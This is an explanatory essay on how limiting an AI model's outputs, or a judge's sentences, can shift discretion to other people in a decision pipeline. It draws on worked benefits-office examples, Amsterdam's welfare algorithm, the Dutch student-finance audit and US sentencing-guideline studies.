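# Where discretion moves when an AI system's outputs are constrained

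## What does it mean for discretion to move?

Discretion is room to choose among permitted actions rather than follow a fixed rule. A benefits caseworker who may query an application or let it through has discretion, while a clerk who must pay every complete claim by Friday has almost none. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) traces the idea through two classic books. Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1969 that officials have discretion wherever the limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how the daily judgments of frontline staff such as teachers, police officers and social workers determine how a policy works in practice, because the rules they apply are often ambiguous or contradictory.

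Many organisations now use AI models in this work to score applicants, rank job seekers, screen posts or draft answers. A model can repeat a mistake across thousands of cases, so developers, employers and legislators limit what it may return. An output constraint is any such limit, for example a refusal, a filter, a fairness adjustment, a hidden input or a fixed recommendation. Debiasing, a common constraint, means changing a model or its data so that its outputs meet a chosen fairness measure across groups.

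When an AI system's outputs are constrained, the people around it still choose what to feed it and what to do with its answers. Discretion is displaced when a limit at one stage of a decision causes discretion, or its effect on outcomes, to increase at another. Writers on criminal sentencing often picture discretion hydraulically, as a fluid that bulges out in one place when squeezed in another. Goldsmith and Yang likewise argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution more than it changes the total amount, but their paper is mainly conceptual. A particular constraint may not have displaced any discretion in a particular office, and whether it did is a question of cause and effect.

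### From choosing a system to hearing an appeal

A decision pipeline is the full chain of choices around a model. For example, a benefits office might use a model to pick files for investigation. Managers first make the deployment choice, deciding whether to use a model, which one, and for what. Caseworkers then read incoming applications and refer the ones that look odd, recording household size, income and sometimes a line of notes. These records are the model's only input. An investigator reads the model's output and may follow it, override it (depart from its recommendation) or escalate the file to a more senior colleague. Someone then decides whether to stop or reclaim the benefit, and the claimant may appeal. Everything before the model's output is upstream of it, and everything after is downstream.

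The output can be a score or a recommendation. A risk score is a number predicting how likely something is, such as an error in a welfare application. A recommendation is an action suggested on the basis of the score, and it also depends on a policy choice about how high the score must be to prompt that action. In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check on incoming welfare applications. The model computed a score from 15 features, and applications above 0.56 went forward for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that the pilot flagged too many people and suggested that the cut-off was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations without changing any applicant's score.

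Real pipelines can be longer than this and badly documented. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the Barcelona city council's job-matching service, which searches for candidates on a commercial platform, and counted seven stages. Analysts turn an employer's wishes into search keywords without a standard vocabulary, and they keep no record of what they typed. The platform returns some profiles, and nobody records who was left out. The analysts then choose a shortlist without written criteria. Galdón-Clavell points out that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit of the tool but no assessment of the pipeline around it.

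### A model that passes its test

Suppose the benefits office serves two groups, A and B, of 10,000 people each, and investigates every file the model flags. At first the staff refer 10% of each group, and the model flags 20% of the referred A files and 30% of the referred B files. The office then has the model debiased so that it flags 25% of the referred files from each group. Over the same period, the staff shift to referring 8% of A and 12% of B.

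| | Staff refer (A / B) | Model flags, of those referred (A / B) | Investigated, of the whole group (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 10% / 10% | 20% / 30% | 2.0% / 3.0% |
| After, had staff carried on as before | 10% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 2.5% / 2.5% |
| After, as it happened | 8% / 12% | 25% / 25% | 2.0% / 3.0% |

The office still investigates 200 people from A and 300 from B, though the individuals may differ because a different set of files reaches the model. A member of B is still one and a half times as likely as a member of A to be investigated. At the start, that whole factor came from the model (30 over 20), and now it all comes from the referrals (12 over 8). An auditor who looked only at the model would find that the ten-point gap between the groups had disappeared.

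Theoretical work shows that this can happen. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that a compound decision, such as picking interviewees and then picking hires from among them, can be unfair even when each component is fair. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) uses a stricter notion of fairness, that similar people should receive similar treatment. It proves that unfairness can be arbitrarily large with just two stages, and that naive auditing fails to uncover it. Both results concern what is possible and don't establish whether caseworkers actually respond to a debiased model by referring different people.

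### Which fairness test?

The office's model flags the same share of each group, so it passed a test of equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity. Two other measures are widely used. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, require that people without errors in their files be equally likely to be flagged in every group, and that people with errors be equally likely to be missed. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so about 60% of the people scored at 0.6 should have errors, whether they are in group A or group B. For a yes-or-no flag, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires the same share of flags to be correct in each group.

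*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines three fairness criteria in terms of independence, where Ŷ is the model's output, Y is the truth and G is the group. Equal selection rates mean that Ŷ is independent of G. Equal error rates mean that Ŷ is independent of G once Y is known. Predictive parity means that Y is independent of G once Ŷ is known.

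One model can look biased in opposite directions depending on the measure. Lighthouse Reports worked through the figures for Amsterdam's first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Share flagged, among those not worth investigating | 44% | 26% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The first two rows show non-Dutch applicants worse off, and the last shows the Dutch worse off. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47% of the Dutch, counted as worth investigating. When such base rates differ, no imperfect model can have both equal error rates and predictive parity. These base rates are uncertain because the labels, as the city admitted, left room for subjective interpretation. Amsterdam chose another measure, the share of each whole group that was wrongly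 flagged, reasoning that the burden of needless investigation should fall evenly. That choice was defensible, but it was also an exercise of discretion, made well before a case reached a caseworker.

Error rates and calibration are also hard to measure in a pipeline because they require the truth about each case, and an office mostly learns the truth about the files it opens. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, spent eleven years checking whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. For *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) had data on 298,882 of these students but true outcomes for only the 3,179 whom DUO had reviewed by hand, so they used selection rates instead. The known outcomes were also not a fair sample. *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination*, a report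 by the foundation Algorithm Audit, found that checks had turned up more improper grants among students with a non-European migration background mainly because DUO inspected that group too much.

All these measures can be applied to the model's output or to the outcome of the whole pipeline, and in the benefits office the two results differ. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness only makes sense as a property of the whole decision-making system, and that the metrics are at best diagnostics that might alert someone to a problem in that system. The worked example supports at least the second claim.

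### Four explanations for the same gap

An auditor visiting the benefits office today finds that the model flags 25% of each group and that staff refer 8% of A and 12% of B. One of several possible explanations is that the bias has moved into the referrals.

The change may be displacement. In that case, the staff noticed that the model was flagging fewer B files than before and began referring more of them themselves. The constraint caused the change, and without it the staff would still refer 10% of each group.

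Or the staff may have referred B more often all along, and nobody checked until the model had been ruled out as the cause. The DUO case resembles this. A simple set of rules gave each student a score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Caseworkers then chose whom to visit, and according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) they added other criteria, such as whether the student lived alone and how many square metres each resident had. National statistics, reported in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), later showed that the rules were twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background high risk as students of Dutch descent. The caseworkers selected students with a migration background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as the rest. Even among students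 whom the rules had rated low risk, the ratio was 1.8. Human selection therefore added a great deal to the disparity, but no one had debiased the score, so there was no constraint that could have moved discretion to the caseworkers. Prejudice also isn't the only possible cause. Statistics Netherlands cautioned that work instructions, such as one to skip student housing, could produce the same pattern.

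A third possibility is that someone moved the discretion on purpose. Goldsmith and Yang describe SALER, a system that warns officials in the Spanish region of Valencia about irregularities in public procurement. Its alerts are starting points, and civil servants keep full authority to interpret or override them. If the benefits office had told its caseworkers to rely more on their own judgment once the model became stricter, the extra discretion would be intended. The policy might still be bad, because De-Arteaga and colleagues note that human overrides can create disparities even when a model's output shows none, though they can also reduce disparities that a model produces.

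Finally, evasion differs from all of these because the action is not permitted. If the rules forbid opening an investigation without a flag, an investigator who opens one anyway and logs it as a routine phone call is not using discretion. A caseworker who refers more B files within the rules is using discretion, even if the aim is to undo the debiasing. Where the instructions are vague, it is less clear whether an action is permitted, and so whether it is discretion or evasion.

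### Telling displaced discretion from discretion newly noticed

These two are the hardest to separate because they can produce identical figures. For example, a second benefits office could have staff who have always referred 8% of A and 12% of B. Its old model flagged 20% and 30% of those files, so 1.6% of A and 3.6% of B faced investigation. After debiasing, 2.0% of A and 3.0% of B do. The two offices now have the same figures at every stage, but in the second office no discretion moved, and debiasing cut B's risk of investigation from 2.25 times A's to 1.5 times. Someone who saw only the current figures might conclude that the reform had failed in both offices.

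Telling them apart requires a record of referrals from before the constraint. Such records can be hard to find. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study from 2007 of a computer system for allocating subsidies, which logged social workers' decisions but not how much discretion had gone into them. The same gap weakens some of the theory. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's account of a French state monopoly, where rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns and the maintenance crews gained power as a result. The paper argues that rigid rules redistribute discretion to wherever uncertainty remains, and that discretion in such places easily goes unrecognised. These are separate claims, and only a comparison over time can support the first.

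A before-and-after comparison is not enough to show that a constraint moved discretion, because discretion also varies for other reasons. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied how often frontline workers override a policy's recommendation and found peaks on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Debiasing a model at the start of a fiscal year could therefore appear to cause a rise in overrides that would have happened anyway. Slow trends can also mislead. In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a change to the platform midway could have appeared to cause the decline.

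So the benefits office needs a comparison, ideally a sister office that kept the old model. If referrals there also shifted from 10% of each group to 8% and 12%, something other than the constraint caused the shift, perhaps a run of B applications with more mistakes. If referrals there did not change, the constraint is the likely cause. The case is stronger if staff treat an identical set of test files differently before and after the change, and stronger again if the referral gap closes once the office lifts the constraint. Measuring how much each stage contributes to the final disparity is a further problem.

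Amsterdam shows how easily a city can lose the chance to make such comparisons. To debias Smart Check, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applications that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among applications that had not. On test data, the gap in wrongful flags nearly vanished. In the live pilot, the gap reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The new disparity lay in the model's own flags, so it was not displacement. But the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer check how they would have handled the same applications.

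## Did sentencing guidelines move discretion from judges to prosecutors?

American courts have provided several of the before-and-after comparisons that Amsterdam lost the chance to make with its caseworkers. From the late 1970s, many states and then the federal government adopted sentencing guidelines, which tie a sentence to the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. The guidelines limit human judges rather than the algorithms that some courts now use, but they raise the same question of whether one decision-maker gains the discretion that another loses.

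Before guidelines, a judge could usually impose any sentence the statute allowed, and statutes allow wide ranges. The federal range for computer fraud is zero to 30 years. *Displaced Discretion* (Vance and Oleson, 2014) recounts that one defendant might go to prison while an identical defendant in the next courtroom got probation. In 1972 the federal judge Marvin Frankel called this lawlessness, and he later proposed guidelines to fix it.

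Prosecutors also had a great deal of discretion, and most guidelines did not limit it. They choose the charges, and nearly all federal convictions follow a guilty plea rather than a trial. In a charge bargain, the prosecutor drops or reduces a charge in return for the plea. In a sentence bargain, the two sides agree on some part of the punishment, such as little or no jail time.

Before the guidelines existed, Ohlin and Remington's *Sentencing Structure* (1958) gave a reason to expect that prosecutors would take over the discretion judges lost. They argued that most defendants expect a conviction and care mainly about the sentence. Police, prosecutors and courts lack the resources to try every case, so they need guilty pleas, which a judge with discretion can encourage by offering lighter sentences. If the law fixes the sentence, prosecutors come under pressure to accept pleas to lesser charges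 instead. Ohlin and Remington called such adjustments "accommodative responses" and thought agencies would make them to continue their usual work at the usual cost.

Twenty years later this became a standard objection to sentencing reform. Alschuler (1978), in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power*, raised it against the proposals of the day for fixed and presumptive sentences. Schulhofer (1979), in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Federal Sentencing Reform*, warned that guidelines restricting judges could create worse disparities than they removed, partly because federal prosecutors were younger and less experienced than judges and decided out of public view. The hydraulic image was already familiar by 1984, when Candace McCoy compared criminal justice to a set of brakes (quoted in Vance and Oleson).

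The hydraulic metaphor goes further than Ohlin and Remington's argument. Fluid in a hydraulic system keeps its volume, so the metaphor implies that all the discretion taken from judges reappears somewhere else. Ohlin and Remington's argument requires only that the need for guilty pleas continues after judges lose the power to reward them.

### A limit on judges alone

By 1987 the hydraulic idea was so well established that most researchers assumed displacement existed and went straight to describing it, as Miethe (1987) complained in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*. Miethe chose Minnesota to test whether discretion had moved from judges to prosecutors.

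Minnesota's guidelines took effect in May 1980 and were unusually strict. They set a narrow range for the length of a prison sentence and governed whether the offender went to prison at all, a decision that most states left open. Judges could consider only the severity of the offence and the offender's criminal record. No statewide rules covered prosecutors. In a survey of county prosecutors' offices, 9% of counties had a formal policy on plea bargaining, 62% had an informal one and the rest had none.

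Minnesota's guidelines provide a clean test because they limit judges tightly, took effect on a known date, and leave prosecutors free. If constraining discretion always moves it elsewhere, it should have moved here. Looser guidelines provide a weaker test because many are voluntary or simply describe past average sentences, so judges lose little discretion that prosecutors could gain. However, the whole state of Minnesota changed at once, so there was no comparison group like the sister office that kept its old model.

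### Minnesota before and after

Miethe used three samples of convicted felons that Minnesota's sentencing commission had drawn from eight counties, which together handled over 60% of the state's felony cases. The samples came from fiscal year 1978, the first eighteen months under the guidelines, and the following twelve months.

Miethe reasoned that if the hydraulic account was right, plea bargaining should have become more common, since prosecutors now had more to offer. A felon's race, sex, marital status and employment should also have become better predictors of who got a bargain. Miethe cared more about the second prediction, because bargaining can increase for other reasons, such as a rise in crime that leaves prosecutors with too many cases. Both effects should have been larger in the later sample, after people had time to adapt.

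| | 1978 | May 1980 to Oct 1981 | Oct 1981 to Sept 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felons in the sample | 1,273 | 1,369 | 1,738 |
| Charge dismissed in a plea deal | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| Charge reduced in a plea deal | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Sentence concession | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any plea bargain | 76% | 65% | 75% |
| Average severity of the top initial charge (1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |

Bargaining fell at first and then returned to about its earlier level. Sentence concessions dropped partly because the guidelines largely settled the sentence for the roughly one in five felons bound for prison, which left little to negotiate. Prosecutors also did not start filing much heavier charges, which would have given them something to bargain away.

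Miethe then used regressions to see which features of a case predicted the charge and the bargain in each period. The overall pattern did not differ significantly between periods for the initial charge, but it did for bargains, though mostly because of the offence and the county. In Ramsey County, which includes St Paul, felons in 1978 were 14 percentage points more likely to get a sentence concession than felons in the smaller counties, other things being equal. By 1982 they were 54 points less likely. Over the same years their advantage in getting charges dismissed grew from 14 points to 37. That looks a lot like one kind of bargain replacing another, though a change in the county's own plea policy could also have produced it.

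Some social disparities grew after the guidelines and others shrank. Unemployed felons had been about as likely as others to get a sentence concession before the guidelines, but by 1982 they were 11 points less likely. Men already faced more severe initial charges than women, and that gap widened. In 1978, felons who fitted a stereotype of dangerousness (male, non-white, single and unemployed) faced an additional disadvantage of more than 17 points in getting a sentence concession, but this was no longer detectable after the guidelines. Black felons faced significantly heavier charges than white felons in 1982, though the change since 1978 was not statistically significant. Miethe concluded that social differences in bargaining had not grown appreciably, which seems a fair reading of these mixed results.

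After the reform, Miethe found, prosecutors were about three times as likely to reduce charges for felons whose offence and record put them on the prison side of the guidelines' dividing line as for other felons. The ratio had been about the same in 1978, before the line existed, for felons with the same combinations of offence and record. Without the 1978 sample, an observer in 1982 could easily have concluded that prosecutors were steering people around the new rules.

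Miethe suggested several reasons why prosecutors didn't do more with their stronger position. Prosecutors work every day with the same judges and defence lawyers, and together they develop shared ideas of what a given crime deserves. The law of evidence limits what a prosecutor can charge. The large urban offices had adopted at least informal bargaining policies around the same time. Prosecutors may also have seen the guidelines as the first step in a wider reform and restrained themselves in the hope of avoiding rules of their own. Miethe did not test any of these explanations. If the last one is right, the restraint might fade once the threat of regulation had passed.

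The study also sampled only people who had been convicted, so it could not detect a change in whom prosecutors declined to charge, and it ended less than two and a half years after the guidelines took effect. Still, it compared prosecutors' decisions before and after the guidelines strictly limited judges' sentencing, and found little of the shift in discretion to prosecutors that the hydraulic account predicts.

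### Counting bargains and weighing them

Results from Indiana point the other way. When the state moved from indeterminate sentences, in which officials decide the release date later, to determinate ones, plea bargaining rose from 62.4% of cases to 78.4%. John Hewitt and Todd Clear published these figures in 1983, and Vance and Oleson cite them as evidence that prosecutors had adjusted. The increase is large, but Miethe's warning applies to it, because a heavier caseload or another change in the same years could have caused it, and the overall rate does not show whether bargains went to different kinds of people.

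Washington, DC, introduced voluntary guidelines in June 2004. For the doctoral dissertation *Displaced Discretion*, Vance (2009) took random samples of felony convictions from before and after that date, 881 cases in all, and collected the original charges by hand because the existing data began at conviction. Vance found changes in plea bargaining but no significant evidence that discretion or disparity had moved to prosecutors. In the later article, Vance and Oleson examined how often prosecutors reduced charges, how many they dropped and how far the severity level fell. Most of the differences were again not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against displacement than Minnesota's because DC judges were free to ignore the guidelines, although the local sentencing commission reported that they mostly complied.

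Counting bargains also doesn't measure how much each one changes the sentence. Suppose prosecutors let 30% of robbery defendants plead guilty to theft, both before and after a reform. Before the reform, a judge who has read the police report can use the wide range for theft to punish the defendant as a robber, so the bargain has little effect. Under guidelines, theft has its own low range, and the same bargain may take a year off the sentence. The rate of bargaining is still 30%, but the prosecutor's choice now has a much larger effect.

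Vance, Bushway and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, went back to DC to measure this effect, using 266 sentences from before the guidelines and 263 from after. The rate of charge bargaining had not changed, but the effect of a bargain on sentence length had increased slightly. They describe the displacement as modest, and the result is tentative because the samples were small and there was no comparison city. But it suggests that the earlier studies could have missed some displacement by counting bargains without measuring how much each one changed the sentence.

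*Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) points out that sentencing guidelines don't give prosecutors new options, since their discretion was already almost unlimited. But guidelines can give that discretion more effect on the sentence, because the judge can no longer offset it. In a 1996 survey of federal district judges and chief probation officers, about 75% said that prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than anyone else, including judges.

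### Following federal cases from arrest

Federal guidelines took effect in 1987 and were binding until 2005. They placed each defendant in a cell of a grid, with offence level on one axis and criminal history on the other, and the judge normally had to stay within a narrow range, such as eight to fourteen months. The designers foresaw that prosecutors could influence sentences through their choice of charges, so they let judges consider uncharged conduct. A generous charge bargain would then not necessarily produce a light sentence. But plea agreements usually included an agreed version of the facts, and in the 1996 survey only 8% of judges said they looked beyond the agreed facts somewhat or very frequently.

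Most studies of racial disparity in federal sentencing compare defendants with the same guideline range. Starr and Rehavi object that prosecutors help to determine that range. Suppose that Black men receive sentences 19.5% longer than white men with the same range. The judges would be offsetting an earlier bias if prosecutors had treated white defendants more harshly and raised their ranges by 19.5%, but adding to an earlier bias if prosecutors had raised the ranges of Black defendants instead. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing only defendants with the same range.

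In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), Rehavi and Starr linked the records of four federal agencies to follow each case from arrest to sentence. Their main sample was 36,659 Black and white male citizens arrested between fiscal years 2006 and 2008. On average, Black men's sentences were about 70% longer than white men's. Most of this gap reflected differences that existed before any charge. Among men arrested for similar offences, the gap at the median was 34%. It fell to 13% after controlling for criminal history, and to about 9% after also controlling for age, education and court district.

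Prosecutors' initial charges could explain more than half of that remaining 9%. Charges with a mandatory minimum, a sentence the judge normally can't go below, mattered most. For example, if police find a gun in the car that took a burglar to the scene, the prosecutor can charge only the burglary or also charge the gun, which adds a mandatory five years. Prosecutors brought charges with a mandatory minimum against 7.5% of white arrestees and, by Rehavi and Starr's estimate, 12.4% of comparable Black arrestees.

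This is good evidence that charging matters, but it does not show that guidelines caused the disparity. Every case in the sample dates from after 2005, when the guidelines had become advisory, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. Prosecutors may have charged Black defendants more harshly for decades before the guidelines existed, just as DUO's caseworkers selected students unevenly without a debiased score to react to. Congress also sets mandatory minimums by statute, so they would bind judges even if there were no guidelines. Some of the gap may reflect differences in conduct that do not appear in the arrest records, and Rehavi and Starr do not claim to have proved discrimination.

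In *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing*, Schmitt, Reedt and Blackwell (2013), researchers at the US Sentencing Commission, whose own studies start from the guideline range, criticized the method. They argued that arrest codes are a poor measure of what someone did, since a small fraud and a huge one get the same code, and that prosecutors influence arrests too, because federal prosecutors often help decide whom to arrest. Rehavi and Starr partly answered these criticisms. Their estimate barely changed when they dropped cases in which the indictment came before the arrest, or when they added details from police notes, such as any mention of guns or conspiracy, though neither check accounts for the size of a fraud.

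The objection about coverage is harder to answer. Drug and immigration cases make up more than 60% of the federal caseload, and the main sample excluded both. Drug trafficking alone accounts for over three quarters of the cases with a mandatory minimum. Rehavi and Starr left drug cases out because the charging records did not give drug quantities. When they added these cases to a more limited analysis, the unexplained gap grew to nearly 13%, but that analysis had to rely on mandatory minimums at conviction. Schmitt and colleagues noted that these minimums result from the same bargaining that Starr and Rehavi had criticised other researchers for building into their controls. The charging result is therefore fairly secure for the firearms, fraud and violent cases in the main sample, but much less secure for federal courts as a whole.

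### When the limit came off

We can learn as much from lifting a limit as from imposing one. In January 2005, the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could depart from it much more freely, and the rate of departures jumped immediately.

The Sentencing Commission reported that racial disparity then grew. Among men with similar guideline ranges, it found that Black men's sentences were 5.5% longer than white men's just before *Booker*, 15.2% longer in the nearly three years after it, and 19.5% longer from December 2007, when further rulings had given judges more freedom. However, the 5.5% gap was low compared with the 11.2% gap between 1998 and early 2003, when the guidelines were also binding.

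Starr and Rehavi instead measured the racial gap from arrest onward, this time including drug cases, and found no growth between 2003 and 2009. Their estimate of the trend was slightly downward but imprecise. They also looked for a sudden break at the date of the ruling, because a gradual change over several years could have many causes. The gap did not jump, and may have narrowed a little. Judges had regained a good deal of discretion without any visible increase in racial disparity between arrest and sentencing.

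Both findings could in principle be right. If the gap among men with similar guideline ranges grew while the gap measured from arrest stayed level, disparity from charging and plea bargaining may have shrunk as disparity from judges increased, as the hydraulic account would predict when a limit is removed. Starr and Rehavi have a simpler explanation, that the Commission's figures are an artefact of its method. For example, the Commission controlled for whether the judge had departed from the guidelines, and so excluded part of the decision it was studying. Schmitt and colleagues replied that this control reflects the steps a judge must follow, and that the racial gap would have looked even larger without it.

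The one reaction Starr and Rehavi saw among prosecutors was a brief increase, immediately after *Booker*, in charges with mandatory minimums against Black defendants. These charges were the only remaining way to bind judges at sentencing, so prosecutors may have been trying to keep the influence they were losing. Starr and Rehavi are cautious about all their *Booker* results because the ruling changed the law for every serious federal offence on the same day, which left no comparison group, and lower courts had already been in confusion for months. Their method can also detect only immediate effects.

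*Booker* made the guidelines advisory, but it did not fully reverse the change made in 1987. Between late 2007 and 2011, about 81% of federal sentences were still either within the guideline range or below it at the government's request. As long as most judges choose to follow the guidelines, prosecutors keep much of whatever power the binding guidelines gave them.

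## Why would limiting one stage of a decision change another?

The hydraulic metaphor suggests that discretion will reappear somewhere after it is limited, but doesn't explain why. Ohlin and Remington's reason was that courts would still need guilty pleas after judges lost the power to reward them. Later theory offers other reasons, several of which apply even if nobody resists or notices the limit.

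Limiting one stage of a decision can change another through four main mechanisms. In substitution, a person pursues the same goal through whichever choice is still free. A limit can also withhold information that would have corrected someone's mistaken belief. In composition, stages that each look fair combine into an unfair process. In selection, a biased process has already filtered the people on whom a model is adjusted for fairness, so the model remains unfair to the wider population. The remedy depends on the mechanism, since closer supervision might stop substitution but would not supply missing information.

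### Substituting one choice for another

After debiasing, the benefits office's model flags 25% of the referred B files, down from 30%. If the staff still refer 1,000 members of B, the number who face investigation falls from 300 to 250. Suppose one caseworker makes all the referrals and believes 300 was about right. Each extra referral has a one in four chance of leading to an investigation, so the caseworker could make up the missing 50 with 200 extra referrals, which is the shift from 10% to 12% in the original example.

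Whether the caseworker bothers depends on costs and benefits. Let v be the value to the caseworker of one more investigation, q the chance that the model flags a referred file, c the effort of making a referral, p the chance that a supervisor questions it, and F the trouble that this would cause. An extra referral is worthwhile if

q × v > c + p × F

Suppose a referral takes ten minutes and no supervisor ever checks. With q at 0.25, the caseworker will make extra referrals if one more investigation is worth more than 40 minutes of work. Now suppose supervisors question one referral in ten, and the caseworker would work five extra hours to avoid being questioned. Then p × F is 30 minutes, and an investigation has to be worth more than 160 minutes of work. Even occasional checks can deter substitution if the caseworker minds them enough.

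Before debiasing, q was 0.30, and an unsupervised caseworker needed to value an investigation at only 33 minutes. Debiasing made each B referral less likely to lead to an investigation, so a caseworker who valued investigations the same as before would now refer fewer B files. Substitution happens here only if the limit raises v, as it does for a caseworker who has a target in mind and sees the total fall short, but not for one who judges each file on its merits and never counts the results.

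Sentencing guidelines should encourage substitution more than this, because they increase each charge bargain's effect on the sentence, which raises q. Miethe still found little displacement in Minnesota and suggested explanations that fit the other terms. If prosecutors and judges already agreed on what a crime deserved, v was small. The law of evidence makes some charges difficult or impossible to bring, which raises c. If prosecutors feared that open manipulation would lead to rules limiting their own discretion, F was large.

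An algorithm also leaves many choices to the people who build and use it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) lists the outcome it predicts, the inputs it may consider and the sample it learns from, and notes that people can sometimes override it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that these choices are easier to examine than a recruiter's motives, because an investigator can change one feature of an applicant and rerun the algorithm to see how the result changes. But this works only if organisations have to keep the data and the code. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

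In the model, good records raise p. In the Barcelona job-matching service, p would be low, because searches are not recorded and Galdón-Clavell found no feedback loop that would reveal a discriminatory pattern after candidates reach the employer. An analyst could therefore work around a constraint on the platform with little risk. This is a reason to check for substitution in Barcelona, but it is not evidence that any has happened.

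Removing discretion at a later stage can also make an earlier one easier to manipulate. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) models an adviser who has private information and sends reports to a decision-maker at no cost. The adviser can game a decision-maker who commits to a fixed rule, but has less to gain from a misleading report if a human might instead consider what it implies and respond. For example, a caseworker who learns that the benefits model treats a recent house move as a warning sign could mention moves in the notes on B files and omit them from the notes on A files. An experienced investigator might notice the pattern, but the model would process each note as usual.

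### Beliefs that go uncorrected

Substitution requires a person who wants a particular result. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) describes someone who only wants to be accurate but starts with a mistaken belief about two groups. Hiding group membership from the algorithm can then leave that belief uncorrected.

Suppose this person has to guess people's scores on a maths test. The person believes men average 60 and women average 50, so the believed gap δ (women minus men) is −10. In truth both groups average 60, so the true gap Δ is 0. The person's uncertainty about each average has a standard deviation τ of 5, and individual scores vary around their group's average with a standard deviation σ of 10. An algorithm has the scores of n = 32 earlier test-takers, 16 men and 16 women.

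A group-blind algorithm reports one average, 60, for all 32 test-takers, which is higher than the 55 the person expected. The average doesn't separate men from women, so the person raises their estimates for both by the same amount, and the gap they believe exists between the groups is still δ.

A group-specific algorithm reports a separate average for men and for women. The person now combines each prior belief with that group's own data, giving the data a weight of

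w = (n/2)τ² / (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

and the belief a weight of 1 − w. Subtracting the men's estimate from the women's gives an expected gap of (1 − w)δ + wΔ. With 16 scores per group, w is 400/500, or 0.8, so the gap shrinks to 0.2 × −10 = −2. The weight w approaches 1 as the data grow.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Belief before any advice | 60 | 50 | −10 |
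| After a group-blind average of 60 | 64 | 54 | −10 |
| After group-specific averages of 60 and 60 | 60 | 58 | −2 |

The group-blind average even makes the person's estimate for men less accurate, because the person attributes half of the surprise to men when all of it was about women.

Testing these algorithms on their own would favor the one that gives worse advice. If an office used the predictions automatically, the group-blind algorithm would guarantee a gap of zero. With so few scores, it would also be slightly more accurate, because it averages over twice as many people. By the paper's formulas, its expected squared error is 103, compared with 106 for the group-specific algorithm. When the biased person makes the final guess, the error is 128 with group-blind advice and 106 with group-specific advice, and the gap is also larger with group-blind advice.

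Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for large samples, without assuming that beliefs follow a bell curve. The result still depends on several conditions:

- The person must overestimate the gap. Someone who believes there is no gap when the true one is −10 would move to −8 after seeing group-specific data, so the disparity would grow.
- The belief must be open to evidence. If τ is zero, so is w, and no amount of data makes a difference.
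- The problem must be a belief. Someone who simply prefers men will not change course on learning that women score just as well.
- The data must be sound. If past discrimination has distorted the recorded scores, group-specific averages pass the distortion on, and leaving group membership out may be more accurate.

For the two shifts to be exactly equal, the person must also be equally unsure about both groups. Someone who was certain about men and unsure about women would attribute most of the good news to the women, so the gap would shrink even with group-blind advice.

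Whether this mechanism displaces any discretion depends on what the office used before. If it had no algorithm and adopts a group-blind one, the gap stays at −10, so the limit has only failed to help. In an office that switches from group-specific to group-blind advice, the gap goes from −2 to −10. The limit has then made the staff's belief affect the outcome five times as much as before, even though nobody's beliefs or intentions changed.

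### Guessing maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had done on a six-question maths test. Each participant saw up to twelve profiles listing a test-taker's age, gender and education, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each profile came with the average score of a set of other test-takers, which stood in for the algorithm. Some participants saw averages that pooled men and women, and others saw averages for the gender of the person in the profile. In both groups, the averages either had no further restriction, were limited to people in the same age range, or were limited to people of the same age range and education.

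In the pool of 396 test-takers, the women had done better than the men. Participants with pooled averages nevertheless guessed that the men had done better, although this error shrank as the averages accounted for age and education. The guesses of participants with gender-specific averages showed no detectable gap between men and women. These results weight each profile by how common such people were in the pool.

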